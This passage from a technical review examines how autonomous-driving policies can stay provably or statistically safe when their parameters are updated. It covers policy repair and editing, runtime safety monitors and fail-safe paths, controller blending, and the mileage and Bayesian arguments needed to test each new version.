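Finally, the method computes which states can enter and leave the box and checks that the certificate's value stays at or below zero when the car crosses the box's edge.

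The tests used a car that has to climb a hill, a pendulum, and two small control problems called B1 and B2. The researchers added five obstacles to each, one at a time.

| Test system | Repair, first obstacle | Repair, each later obstacle | Full retraining, first obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 68 s | 14–15 s | 1,516 s |
| B2 | 50 s | 11–54 s | 1,310 s |
| Mountain Car | 322 s | 28–29 s | 1,114 s |
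| Pendulum | 932 s | 83–86 s | failed within 7,200 s |

The method repaired all 20 cases, 15 of them with the linear program alone. The median time was 29 s. Full retraining succeeded in only three cases. The reported average speedup of 17.3 comes from those three, with individual speedups of about 22, 26 and 3.5. In simulations with up to three obstacles, the repaired systems succeeded in all 200 runs of every configuration, while a runtime monitor succeeded in 97% to 100%. After five obstacles, the average reward was 16.2% below that of the original policy.

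Even the fastest repair took 11 s, and a car at 50 km/h covers about 150 m in that time. The method might suit roadworks known well in advance, but not a pedestrian who steps into the road. It also treats the obstacle's position and the model of motion as exact.

If the policy's parameters changed again after the repair, most of the benefit would be lost. The old certificate remains valid outside the box only because the policy there has not changed. If θ' were used everywhere, engineers would have to recheck the third condition inside and outside the box and recompute which states cross its edge. The survival condition would seldom help, because the repair doesn't require the value to stay any distance below zero. Engineers could treat the whole state space as one repair region, but the method works poorly on large regions. On two of the four systems, widening the margin around the obstacle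 by 40% made both of the quicker repairs fail.

### Editing the policy where the car can still recover

In *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, Guan and Li (November 2026) start with a driving policy that is safe most of the time and try to correct its unsafe behavior without changing the rest. The policy's feasible set contains the states from which it will stay safe forever. Its recoverable set contains the states outside the feasible set from which some other sequence of actions would bring the car safely back to the feasible set in a finite time.

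The edited policy is

π_r(s) = π(s) + g(s)·δ(s).

The original policy π keeps its parameters. A new network δ learns corrections, and a gate g is 1 in the recoverable set and 0 elsewhere. Inside the feasible set, the edited policy gives exactly the same commands as π.

The method finds the feasible set by starting with all currently safe states and repeatedly removing any from which the policy moves to an unsafe or already removed state, until none remain to remove. It then gives each safe state outside this set a score of β^k, where k is the number of steps the car needs to return to the set and β is slightly below 1. With β = 0.99, a return in ten steps scores about 0.90. A state with no safe way back scores zero. Training alternates between estimating these scores and improving the corrections.

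Guan and Li prove that this procedure converges to the fastest safe recovery, and that the car stays safe forever as long as every disturbance leaves it in the feasible or the recoverable set. Both proofs assume that the current state and action fully determine the next state, and that the gate identifies without error which set the car is in.

The implemented system does not meet the second assumption, so its safety has to be measured. Two neural networks estimate the sets, and one learns from simulated drives of limited length, so "safe forever" becomes "safe until the end of the drive". The gate opens when estimated feasibility falls below 0.3 and estimated recoverability is at least 0.1, and it closes when estimated feasibility rises above 0.9.

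They tested it in closed loop on 1,708 scenarios from nuPlan, a benchmark built from recorded urban driving. They counted an outcome as unsafe if the car collided or left the drivable area. For comparison, they retrained all of the original policy's parameters by reinforcement learning on the same training scenarios.

| Policy | Originally unsafe scenarios repaired (of 244) | Originally safe scenarios still safe (of 1,464) | Unsafe scenarios in total |
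|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 1,464 | 244 |
| Edited | 117 | 1,451 | 140 |
| All parameters retrained | 111 | 871 | 726 |

The paper's headline 48% reduction in safety incidents counts the repaired scenarios but not the 13 that became unsafe. Including those, the net reduction is 43%. Those 13 failures could not have happened with an exact gate and perfect corrections, so they give some idea of how far the networks fall short of the theory.

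Retraining the whole policy repaired almost as many scenarios but tripled the number of unsafe ones. The comparison is somewhat unfair to full retraining, because the training data contained only scenarios in which the original policy had failed, and a manufacturer would normally include ordinary driving too. It still illustrates how much an unrestricted update can damage behaviour that was safe before.

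In one repaired scenario, a vehicle from a side road moves into the car's path near a red light. The original policy slows down and collides with it. The edited policy intervenes three times, for 2.1 s in total, speeds up, and passes with 0.53 m of clearance. That counts as safe in this test, but such a small clearance could easily violate a fixed criterion that sets a minimum distance.

A later change to the original policy would invalidate the edit. The feasible set depends on π, and a new policy π' has a different one, so the gate might stay closed in a state where π' leads to a crash. The network that estimates feasibility also takes the original model's internal features as input, and retraining would change them. Engineers would have to simulate new drives and retrain the gate and the corrections. Updating only δ is much safer. δ has no effect while the gate is closed, so if the gate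 is exact, a bad update could do harm only in states where the original policy would eventually have failed.

### When the dynamics are uncertain

A reachable set ignores likelihood, so a one-in-a-million skid counts as much as an everyday event. If engineers know how likely different outcomes are, they can instead bound the probability that the car ever reaches an unsafe state.

Katz and colleagues do this by dividing the states into cells and using a network verifier to find the set A_c of actions that the policy might take somewhere in cell c. The bound for a cell is

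P(c) = max over actions a in A_c of Σ p_i · P(c_i),

where p_i is the probability of outcome i of that action and c_i is the worst cell that outcome could lead to. Unsafe cells have P = 1. A computer starts with zero everywhere else and repeats the calculation until the values settle. The result is never below the true probability, as long as the model of the motion is right.

Suppose the policy always brakes in a certain cell. With probability 0.95 the tyres grip and the car reaches a cell with P = 0.001. Otherwise it slides into one with P = 0.02. The bound is 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.02, or about 0.2%. After an update, the verifier finds that the policy might coast in one corner of the cell, and coasting leads to a cell with P = 0.01 if the tyres grip and one with P = 0.1 if the car slides. The bound for the whole cell rises to about 1.5%, however small the corner is. Splitting the cell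 would confine the higher bound to the part where coasting is possible.

The old bounds stay valid for any new network whose possible actions in each cell c all belong to the old set A_c. In that case, engineers would have to rerun the verifier but could keep the probabilities.

Katz and colleagues applied the method to aircraft collision-avoidance networks with four inputs and five hidden layers of 25 neurons. Their model allows for a pilot who accelerates in the wrong direction 20% of the time. Finding the cells and their actions took about 11 minutes on one processor. The number of cells can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, so the method does not extend to camera images.

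None of this allows for people who change their behaviour because the car has changed. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, address this for a car and a pedestrian. The car predicts the pedestrian's path and keeps clear of everything within a radius r of it. Data from drives under the current policy show how large a radius q is needed to contain the real path with a probability of 90%. For the next policy, the radius becomes

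r = q + β·(largest change in any of the car's commands),

where β here limits how far the pedestrian's path can shift per unit of change in the commands. If q is 0.6 m, β is 0.5 m for each m/s, and no commanded velocity changes by more than 0.4 m/s, the new radius is 0.8 m. The rule resembles the survival condition, except that the safety distance grows to make room for the update. Since the new plan depends on the radius and the radius on the new plan, the method has to solve for both together.

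In simulation, with 1,000 drives after each update, this rule kept the pedestrian inside the radius at least as often as intended. When the researchers remeasured q after each update but left out the second term, the share of paths inside the radius fell almost to zero in the early rounds.

The policy in this study is a planned sequence of commands, not a neural network. For a learned policy, engineers would first need to prove a limit on how much the commands change when its parameters change. The guarantee is also weak by road safety standards, at 90% per drive with 95% confidence at each update. It depends on β, which the researchers could derive because they had written the simulated pedestrian's behaviour. For real pedestrians, β would have to be estimated from data, and a single person who reacts more strongly than the estimate allows could make the radius too small.

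## Can a fixed safety monitor make the parameters irrelevant?

Only one condition in a barrier-certificate proof involves the policy. From any acceptable state, the policy's action must lead to another acceptable state. Instead of proving this for each new network, engineers can enforce it while the car drives by placing a fixed safety monitor between the policy and the car's controls. The monitor checks each proposed action and replaces any that fails with one from a fallback controller, which might brake hard in the current lane.

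Let C be the set of states from which the fallback can keep the car safe forever. The monitor accepts an action only if the car will stay safe until the next check and be in C at that point. Otherwise the fallback acts, which also keeps the car safe and inside C. A car that starts in C therefore never leaves it. This argument doesn't depend on the parameters θ, so one proof covers every release and every version a car might produce between two camera frames, even one that outputs random commands.

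The parameters can therefore become irrelevant to whether the car obeys the rule that the monitor enforces. But the proof assumes that the monitor has accurate positions for the car and the obstacles, that everything moves as the motion model allows, and that the monitor runs on time. An update can make some of these assumptions false, and how well the car drives still depends on θ.

### A proof for one motorway lane

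Prebet and colleagues derived a monitor for motorway driving using KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion. Their model has two cars in one lane. The car in front may change its acceleration at any moment, within fixed limits. The controlled car chooses an acceleration at least once every T seconds and can always brake at b or harder. Neither car reverses or exceeds a top speed.

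Suppose the controlled car is behind and its proposed acceleration is a. As in the earlier following-distance rule, the worst case is that the front car brakes as hard as it can, at B. The required gap comes from the same formula, with T as the reaction time and a in place of the largest possible acceleration. If the proposal is to brake at b or harder, the gap only has to exceed the difference between the two cars' stopping distances. A separate case covers a car that will stop before the next check.

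With the values from the earlier example (both cars at 20 m/s, T = 0.5 s, b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s²), accelerating at 2 m/s² requires a gap of 40.375 m, as before. Holding the speed requires 35 m, and braking requires 25 m. At a gap of 38 m, the monitor would block accelerating but allow the car to hold its speed.

The proof shows that if the gap at the start is large enough for braking, the cars never collide, however long the trip. The constants are symbols in the proof, so engineers can insert the values for their own car. KeYmaera X checked each part of the proof in under two minutes.

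The theorem also covers the case where the controlled car is in front and its fallback is to accelerate away from the car behind. When there is one car ahead and another closing in from behind, the two fallbacks conflict, and the two-car proof doesn't resolve that conflict.

### Monitoring the network or verifying it

A tool called ModelPlex turns the proved model into a formula that a computer can evaluate from the network's inputs and outputs. Prebet and colleagues used this formula to check a network that scores braking, holding speed and accelerating. A monitor replaces an unsafe choice with braking, while a shield picks the highest-scoring safe option. They also tried to verify the network against the formula in advance, so that it could run without a monitor or shield.

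Prebet and colleagues simulated 1,000 drives for each combination in the table. In the default traffic, the front car follows a standard traffic model. In the harder test, the front car makes an emergency stop and the controlled car can use only its weakest braking.

| Front car | Network alone: reward, crashes | With monitor: reward, crashes | With shield: reward, crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default traffic | 17.63, 0% | 16.72, 0% | 17.63, 0% |
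| Emergency stop | 5.44, 99.6% | 16.47, 0% | 16.47, 0% |

The monitor lowered the reward by about 5% in default traffic, and the shield did not lower it. In the harder test, each roughly tripled the reward.

The network looked much worse under verification than it had in the default simulation. In 3.6 hours, the verifier listed 14,917 input regions in which the network broke the rule. Simulations started from these regions produced 538 crashes in default traffic, all avoidable by braking.

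The researchers then trained a smaller network, with two layers of 16 neurons, on traffic that braked hard more often. This network had no crashes in 1,000 simulated emergency stops, but the verifier found 11,059 unsafe regions. Simulations started from those regions produced 8,713 crashes with a braking front car.

Verification can be used on systems that have no fallback, and it shows developers where the network fails. But it must be repeated whenever θ changes, and both networks here failed it. The monitor made the first network usable without retraining, at least in simulation.

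### The gap between the model and the simulator

The simulator did not match the model that Prebet and colleagues had proved safe. Its "brake" action originally lowered a target speed instead of applying the brakes, so a car travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s would respond to "brake" by speeding up to 15 m/s. The researchers had to switch to direct braking and train a new network. After an update to a car's low-level controller, a monitor that checks the name of an action and not the physical command could also wrongly assume that "brake" slows the car.

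The simulator also calculates motion in coarse time steps. In 221 of the simulated crashes, the car would have crashed even with emergency braking, which the proof rules out. These crashes depended on the size of the time step, and in the example the researchers examined, a finer step removed the crash.

A full shield checks whether the surroundings behave as modelled and relies on the proof only when they do. Here that check would have switched the shield off in most states, so the researchers relaxed the check. The theorem applies to the model, so it doesn't guarantee the zero crash rates in the table, which are test results from a simulator that departs from the model. Neither the theorem nor the tests show whether the model or the simulator matches a real car.

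### Fail-safe paths in ordinary traffic

Braking in lane is too simple a fallback for a city street. Althoff and Dolan (2014), in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, instead checked planned paths during test drives, by calculating where the car and other road users could be. Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, developed this into a check that computes a new fallback for every plan:

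1. The policy proposes a path, usually based on what other road users will most likely do.
2. The monitor computes every position that each of them could legally reach over the next few seconds.
3. It finds the last point on the proposed path from which an escape still exists.
4. From that point it plans a fail-safe path, by braking or swerving, that ends in a state the car can keep safe indefinitely, such as standing still in a suitable place.

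The car drives the proposed path only if all of this succeeds. Otherwise, it continues on the last approved path, including the fail-safe part at its end. The safety argument is again by induction, starting from a parked car.

Pek and Althoff tested the method in 127 drives with a BMW. One set of tests used a deliberately bad planner that aimed for random speeds and weaved. It accelerated the BMW to about 10 m/s towards a foam car without reacting to it. The fail-safe path took over after 7 s and stopped the BMW just in front of the foam car. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar result in recorded urban scenarios with a planner that did not account for other traffic. An update is unlikely to produce a planner worse than these. *SanDRA* (2025) applies the same kind of check to driving decisions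 made by a language model.

To find out how often the monitor would intervene in ordinary traffic, Pek and Althoff recorded a human driver on a 17 km route into Munich and ran the check afterwards. On the drive with the most interventions, 101 of 6,157 checks failed, or 1.64%. Their percentages imply these causes:

| Cause of the failed check | Number | Justified? |
|---|---|---|
| Driver too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 | Yes |
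| High uncertainty about the surroundings | 18 | Yes |
| Pedestrian suddenly entering the road | 3 | Yes |
| Right-of-way rules missing from the prediction | 33 | No |
| Numerical failure in the path solver | 14 | No |
| Vehicle leaving the mapped area | 7 | No |

The longest unjustified intervention would have lasted 1.75 s and slowed the car by about 30%. This is a small disruption, and better maps and software could reduce it. No fail-safe path controlled the car on this route, however. A learned policy might also cause more or fewer interventions than this driver did.

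The prediction and the fail-safe planner took about 36 ms per check on average. That is close to the 35 ms left over in the earlier timing example, but the car doesn't have to wait for the monitor, because it follows the previous approved plan while the monitor checks a new one.

### When engineers are unsure of the model

A monitor proved safe for a dry road may be unsafe on a wet one. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) starts with several candidate models of the world, each with a monitor proved safe for that model. The car may take only actions that are safe under every remaining model. After each step, the car discards any model whose predictions contradict the observed motion.

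Suppose engineers don't know whether the brakes will deliver 4, 6 or 8 m/s². To stop from 20 m/s, the car needs 50, 33 or 25 m, so it must allow 50 m at first. If a gentle test of the brakes rules out the two weaker candidates, 25 m is enough. One version of the method chooses safe actions that help rule out models, so that it can relax the restrictions sooner.

Fulton and Platzer prove that the system stays safe if the starting set contains an accurate model and some action is always safe under all the remaining models. The guarantee applies while the policy is learning, so it holds even as θ changes. In a simulated cruise-control task with an unknown error in acceleration, there were no crashes in 1,000 training episodes with their method, compared with 204 with an earlier shield that relied on a single model.

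The candidate set comes from verification-preserving model updates, each of which changes a model of the world and adapts its monitor and proof to match. For example, one update adds a disturbance to the equations of motion, and another lets a stationary obstacle move in a circle. These updates take too much computing to make during a drive, so engineers would normally prepare them in advance.

The method depends on the set containing an accurate model. If the car reaches ice and no model in the set includes ice, the theorem does not apply. Once observations have contradicted every model, the published algorithm permits every action, because no monitor remains to forbid any. Engineers would need to add a rule for this case, such as stopping the car. The method must also restore discarded models when conditions change, since a dry stretch of road can lead to a wet one. Fulton and Platzer restore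 the full set when the car moves to a new task, such as from a junction to a pedestrian crossing.

### Learning behind a smooth safety structure

Hard overrides can interfere with learning. When a monitor replaces an action, what happens next doesn't depend on what the network proposed, so the network learns little about how to avoid the next override. To address this, Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, blend the two actions:

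executed action = (1 − λ)·learned action + λ·safe action.

The weight λ depends on a safety margin m, which runs from 1 well inside the safe region to 0 at its boundary:

λ = (e^(p(1 − m)) − 1) / (e^p − 1).

A larger p delays the intervention until the car is closer to the boundary. With p = 3, λ is 0.18 at m = 0.5 and 0.73 at m = 0.1. If the network outputs an acceleration of 1 m/s² and the safe action is braking at 4 m/s², the car roughly holds its speed at m = 0.5 and brakes at about 2.6 m/s² at m = 0.1. At the boundary, a hard trigger sets λ to 1, so the car takes only the safe action.

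Cao and colleagues tested the method, AutoSafe, on four simulated control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, regulating blood glucose, flying a quadrotor and steering a four-legged robot. It had no safety violations in any of them. On the quadrotor, a hard switch with the same kind of fallback averaged 50 violations and learned almost nothing, with a return of 17.5 compared with AutoSafe's 740.8. On the glucose task, the hard switch did slightly better. They also ran AutoSafe on a real cart with a pole, sending its controller new parameters from a remote computer during training, but none of the tests involved driving.

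The violations under the hard switch suggest that the proved fallback alone didn't guarantee safety in the quadrotor simulation. AutoSafe probably avoided violations partly because it intervenes early, which experiments support but the proof does not cover. The network learns p along with the policy, so an update can change how early the safe action takes effect, and only the hard trigger at the boundary stays fixed.

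Blending also suits some driving decisions better than others. A mixture of accelerating and braking is a sensible compromise. But if the policy would pass an obstacle on the left and the fallback would pass it on the right, the average may steer straight into it. AutoSafe ensures that the machine can carry out the blended command, but this doesn't guarantee that the command is safe.

### What a fallback can cost

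Sima and colleagues argue that fallback layers make driving overly cautious and can't improve with new data, which is part of their case for Centaur's updates. They tested a fallback on the planner that Centaur adapts. When uncertainty rose above a threshold, it replaced the planned path with the nearest of 20 paths that had scored well on average. They tried four measures of uncertainty:

| NAVSIM measure | Planner alone | With fallback | Centaur |
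|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 90.3 | 63.1–65.9 | 92.6 |
| Progress | 86.5 | 8.2–13.2 | 85.9 |
| No at-fault collisions | 98.4 | 99.1–99.7 | 99.5 |
| Staying in the drivable area | 97.8 | 99.2–99.5 | 98.9 |

The fallback improved the collision measures but almost stopped the car. Centaur nearly matched its safety scores with hardly any loss of progress.

The trigger here was uncertainty, not a proved rule, so this doesn't show that a proved monitor would reduce progress as much. An uncertainty trigger could fire on a clear road, and it misses confident mistakes, as described earlier. The loss of progress is also larger than the reported threshold can explain. Sima and colleagues' failure-detection figures imply that the cluster-entropy trigger fires in about 30% of frames. Replacing 30% of the paths could lower average progress from 86.5 to about 56 at worst, but progress fell to 8.2.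 The fallback apparently took over in almost every frame, whereas the check in Munich failed 1.64% of the time.

A proved monitor can still be too cautious. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) describes a trade-off in choosing the fail-safe path. Gentle braking is more comfortable but takes longer, so the monitor has to predict further ahead. This enlarges the areas that other road users might occupy, and more plans fail the check. The paper uses a fail-safe deceleration of 4 m/s².

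Engineers can make the monitor less disruptive by giving it more options. The shield in the motorway study chose the best safe action instead of always braking. *Runtime Interchange for Adaptive Re-use of Intelligent Cyber-Physical System Controllers* (Pearce, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes a small racing car whose fixed manager switches between normal driving, cautious following and stopping. With the cautious mode, the car needn't stop for every object ahead. The manager also waits for six clear readings in a row before it returns to normal driving, so that sensor noise doesn't make it switch back too soon.

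### When an update changes what the monitor sees

If a monitor gets the gap to the car in front from the network being updated, its decisions still depend on θ, which is the same problem described earlier for checks between frames.

In the motorway example, suppose the true gap is 30 m but the updated perception layers estimate it as 38 m. Holding speed requires a gap of at least 35 m, so the monitor allows it. If the front car now brakes at 8 m/s², the controlled car hits it at about 6 m/s, even if the monitor orders braking at the next check. The monitor applied the correct formula to an incorrect gap.

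If engineers know the largest possible error, they can add it to the required gap. Pek and Althoff similarly include measurement uncertainty in the space that obstacles might occupy. But an error limit measured for the old perception layers may not hold for the new ones. A safety margin also can't protect a pedestrian the network fails to detect, because there is no obstacle to enlarge. Pek and Althoff assume that the car detects every obstacle as soon as it comes into view.

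Whether updates can affect the monitor therefore depends on the update method. Centaur doesn't change perception, so its updates can't alter the monitor's information about the road, although that information may already contain errors. Under P²-TTA, a monitor that uses the output of the updated layers would lose its guarantee, so it would need a separate distance measurement, such as one from radar.

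An update might also make the policy slower. If the monitor waits for the policy's proposal, the interval between checks can exceed the T in the proof. Engineers can prevent this by having the monitor apply the fallback whenever no proposal arrives in time.

### When other road users break the rules

The guarantee covers only the uncertainties and behaviours in the model, as Althoff and Dolan state. The motorway proof assumes that the front car never brakes harder than B. Pek and Althoff assume that other road users obey the law, although their prediction can be adjusted when a particular road user breaks a rule. They argue that if a collision still happens, one can show that someone else broke the law. That may settle who was at fault, but it won't satisfy a criterion that limits the total number of crashes.

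Changing the policy can also change how often other people break the model's assumptions. Suppose a new release merges into smaller gaps, and drivers behind respond more often by swerving or braking late. The theorem still holds, but the car now spends more time in situations the theorem doesn't cover, so the parameters still affect the crash rate even though the proof doesn't depend on them.

### Interventions as a warning sign

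Monitors can hide a policy's decline, an objection the work on SafeAdapt also raises. In the motorway study's emergency-stop test, the first network never crashed with the monitor in place but crashed in 996 of 1,000 drives without it. Counting only crashes in the monitored drives would therefore have given the network a perfect score.

Recording every intervention answers this objection. The monitor already compares each action with a fixed rule, so it can count failures without needing labels or waiting for an accident. If small updates gradually weaken a car's braking, as in the earlier drift example, the monitor will correct more and more commands, and the rising count can reveal the problem while the car is still safe.

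However, the number of failed checks can be misleading. More than half of those on the Munich drive were unjustified, and heavier traffic alone could increase the number. Engineers can sort the failures by cause, as Pek and Althoff did by hand, and run the old and new policies on the same recordings. Several failed checks in a row may also belong to one event, so counting separate events is more informative than counting checks.

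A falling intervention rate isn't always a sign of improvement either. If an update makes the perception layers miss cyclists, a monitor that relies on those layers will intervene less often around cyclists. In AutoSafe, λ can fall because the policy has become safer or because the network has learned a larger p, which reduces the intervention at the same margin. In the cart-pole tests, p rose when the task conflicted more strongly with the safe action.

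It therefore helps to record the safety margin and the policy's original proposal along with each intervention. Engineers can then simulate what would have happened without the monitor. A car that adapts on the road could also return to its last approved parameters when the number of interventions exceeds a preset limit.

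## How much testing does each new version need?

Even for a car with a formally verified monitor, no proof establishes a limit on deaths per mile in real traffic, so engineers have to estimate the rate from driving or tests. Fatal crashes are so rare that engineers may replace a version before it has driven far enough for a useful estimate.

### The failure-free distance

Suppose a car has the same probability p of a fatal crash in every mile, and what happens in one mile doesn't affect the next. The probability of driving n miles without a fatal crash is then (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−pn). To support a claim that the rate is below p, engineers choose a confidence level c and drive until a car with a rate of exactly p would have had only a 1 − c chance of getting that far. Setting e^(−pn) equal to 1 − c gives

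n = −ln(1 − c) / p.

In the United States, human drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a driving model would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death (−ln(0.05)/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) = 2.996/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸)). Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published this figure in 2016. Strigini (2021) calculates that this would take 100 vehicles 12.5 years of continuous driving at 25 miles an hour.

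The amount of testing needed depends heavily on the criterion. Showing that a model has no more than one minor collision per million miles takes 3 million miles without such a collision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest a target of one fatal accident in 10⁹ hours, which would take 3 billion hours of driving without a fatal accident.

A car also has to be much safer than the limit to have a good chance of passing. A car ten times as safe as the 2013 average would still have a 26% chance of a fatal crash within the 275 million miles. With one such crash, reaching the same confidence takes about 435 million miles in total.

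If each update resets the mileage count, the test becomes impractical. With a release every three weeks, finishing before the next version would take about 22,000 vehicles driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Waymo's fleet has driven a little over 200 million autonomous miles, across many versions. A strict reset would also erase bad records. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that a fatal crash would force a redesign, which could make the data on that crash obsolete.

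If a car's driving model updates between camera frames, each version might last a tenth of a second, so engineers can only test the car and its update rule as one system. That is reasonable if the failure rate stays roughly constant, but the drift described earlier could make it rise during a long journey.

### Choosing the situations

Most miles are uneventful, so manufacturers also create difficult situations deliberately, in a simulator or on a test track. They divide driving into types of scenario, such as another car cutting in, and vary the speeds, distances and weather within each type. If type i makes up a share sᵢ of real traffic and the car fails in a fraction qᵢ of such scenarios, the overall probability of failure per scenario is

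q = s₁q₁ + s₂q₂ + … + sₙqₙ.

Suppose cut-ins make up 1% of all scenarios, and engineers want to show that the car fails in fewer than one in 1,000 of them. By the formula above, this takes about 3,000 cut-ins without a failure. The engineers could stage these instead of waiting for them to occur in about 300,000 ordinary scenarios. But to turn the result into an overall failure rate, they need to know what share of scenarios are cut-ins. If the share is actually 2%, the limit on cut-ins' contribution doubles from 10 to 20 failures per million scenarios. An update can also change the share, since a version that leaves larger gaps probably leads to more cut-ins.

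In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) argue that testers often stop when they have covered a chosen fraction of the possible scenarios, but that this fraction doesn't show how often the car will still fail. Finding many faults doesn't necessarily make the car much safer either. In a study of large IBM software systems, more than 60% of the faults would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years of operation.

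Their model also shows that neither kind of testing is always better at finding faults. Suppose a single fault makes the car fail in one of every 10,000 ordinary scenarios, and engineers can run 10,000 tests. If they draw scenarios at random from ordinary traffic, they have a 37% chance of missing the fault. Suppose instead that they divide driving into 100 types and test each type 100 times. If the fault lies in a type that makes up 0.1% of traffic, each test of that type has a 1 in 10 chance of exposing it, and the engineers almost certainly find it. If it lies in a type that makes up 10% of traffic, each test of that type has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing it, and they have a 90% chance of missing it.

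Simulation adds its own error. In an illustrative example, Zhao and colleagues compare 500 road scenarios, which include 17 near-misses (3.4%), with 2,000 simulated scenarios, which include 45 (2.25%). They require 95% confidence that the two estimates agree to within two percentage points, and the simulator fails because the confidence is only 83%. After an improvement, the simulator produces 58 near-misses in 2,000 runs (2.9%) and just passes.

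Agreement to within two percentage points is useful for near-misses, but it hardly helps with fatal crashes, which a small road sample will almost never contain. Engineers would also have to repeat the comparison after an update, because a simulator that is accurate for one policy may be inaccurate for the next, as the earlier example of the confusing new policy showed.

### Replacing the car with a smaller model

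*Safety Analysis of Autonomous Driving Systems Based on Model Learning* (2022) describes a way to get a statistical guarantee from far fewer runs. The method treats a learned driving system called LAV as a black box and trains a much smaller network, the surrogate, to predict from a scenario's parameters whether the car will keep a safe distance from other road users. Eight of these parameters describe the weather, including fog density and the angle of the sun.

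The surrogate has 100 neurons in each hidden layer. It starts with 900 samples and goes through ten rounds of refinement. Verifying a network of this size is far easier than verifying a full driving system.

The guarantee uses an error rate of 0.01 and a significance level of 0.001. This means that, with 99.9% confidence, the surrogate's predictions stay within their stated error margin in at least 99% of scenarios. As a rough guide, the failure-free formula shows that engineers checking a margin fixed in advance would need −ln(0.001)/0.01, or about 690, fresh simulations, none with an error larger than that margin.

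A manufacturer could do that for every release, and would have to, because a surrogate trained on the old version may not describe the new one. But the guarantee allows wrong predictions in up to 1% of scenarios, far too many for a limit of one death in 92 million miles. The 1% also refers to scenarios drawn by the tester, and real traffic may contain a different mix. The method is better suited to finding and comparing weaknesses than to supporting a claim about deaths per mile.

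### Adding prior knowledge

The figure of 275 million miles is calculated as if engineers knew nothing about the car before it started driving. In practice, they may have a proved monitor, years of simulation and experience with similar systems. Bayesian inference combines such knowledge with the driving record. Engineers first assign a probability to each possible failure rate, called the prior, and then adjust these probabilities as the miles accumulate. A result of 95% then means a 95% probability that the car meets the limit, whereas in the failure-free formula, 95% is how often a car that doesn't meet the limit would fail the test.

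Few people can justify a complete prior, and when failures are this rare, an arbitrary choice of prior can determine the answer. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a few beliefs that engineers can defend. The result is the lowest confidence given by any prior compatible with those beliefs.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply this to self-driving cars. Let p be the human rate of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ and p₀ a design goal 100 times lower. Suppose engineers are 90% confident, before any road testing, that the car meets the goal. In the least favourable case, the car either just meets the goal, with probability 0.9, or has a rate just above p, with probability 0.1. Clean miles are more likely in the first case, so they gradually shift the odds. If g is the prior confidence in the goal, reaching confidence c takes

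n = ln[ (c / (1 − c)) · ((1 − g) / g) ] / (p − p₀).

For c = 0.95 and g = 0.9, this is ln(19/9) divided by 1.079 × 10⁻⁸, or 69 million miles. With g = 0.1, it rises to 476 million miles.

Prior knowledge can therefore cut the required driving by three quarters or increase it. The 90% is hard to justify. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on safety subsystems simple enough to verify by ordinary methods, which is another use for the fixed monitors described earlier.

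The formula still treats miles as independent, although a fleet may spend a month on the same quiet roads. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows how to include doubts about independence in the calculation. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) calculates confidence in a classifier that decides when to intervene in a car's driving. If engineers have any doubt about independence, their confidence rises at first as failure-free data accumulates but eventually falls, because a long run of easy conditions can produce the same record.

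### Counting the old version's miles

*Conservative Bayesian inference* can also link two versions of a system. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) gave the first formal treatment of the belief, used informally in many industries, that a new system is no worse than the existing one. Its typical case is a nuclear plant that replaces its protection software. The paper represents the belief as a single probability w that the new system's failure rate is no higher than the old one's, whatever the two rates are.

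Littlewood and colleagues prove that using everything known about the old system as the prior for the new one is too optimistic, even if w is 1. In one of their examples, the old system's expected failure probability is about one in 1,000, and the new one then handles 100,000 demands without a failure. Reusing the old system's prior gives the new system an expected failure probability of about 9 in a million, but 26 in a million is also consistent with believing that the new system is no worse than the old one. The higher figure is possible because the new system could be moderately bad in cases where the old one might have been terrible, and a moderately bad system can pass many more tests before it fails.

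For changed driving software, Zhao and colleagues take the same 90% confidence that the old version met the design goal and add a belief w that the new version is no worse. The least favourable prior has three possibilities, shown here for w = 0.99:

- both versions just meet the goal (probability 0.89);
- both have a rate just above the human one (0.10);
- the old version is almost perfect and the new one has a rate just above the human one (0.01).

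Clean miles with the old version make the second possibility less likely but do nothing to rule out the third. After 69 million of them, the probability of the second falls to about half its starting value relative to the others. The new version then needs the following:

| Belief that the new version is no worse | Confidence before any new miles | New fatality-free miles for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
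| 1 | 95% | 0 |
| 0.99 | 94% | 19 million |
| 0.8 | 74% | about 170 million |

The imaginary fleet of 22,000 vehicles would cover 19 million miles in a day and a half, and the full 275 million in three weeks. At w = 0.8, however, the new version needs more driving than the 69 million miles that were enough for the old one, because this calculation assumes 90% confidence in the old version's design but no separate confidence in the new one's. If engineers can justify the same 90% for the new version directly, they would do better to test it from scratch.

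### A change of season

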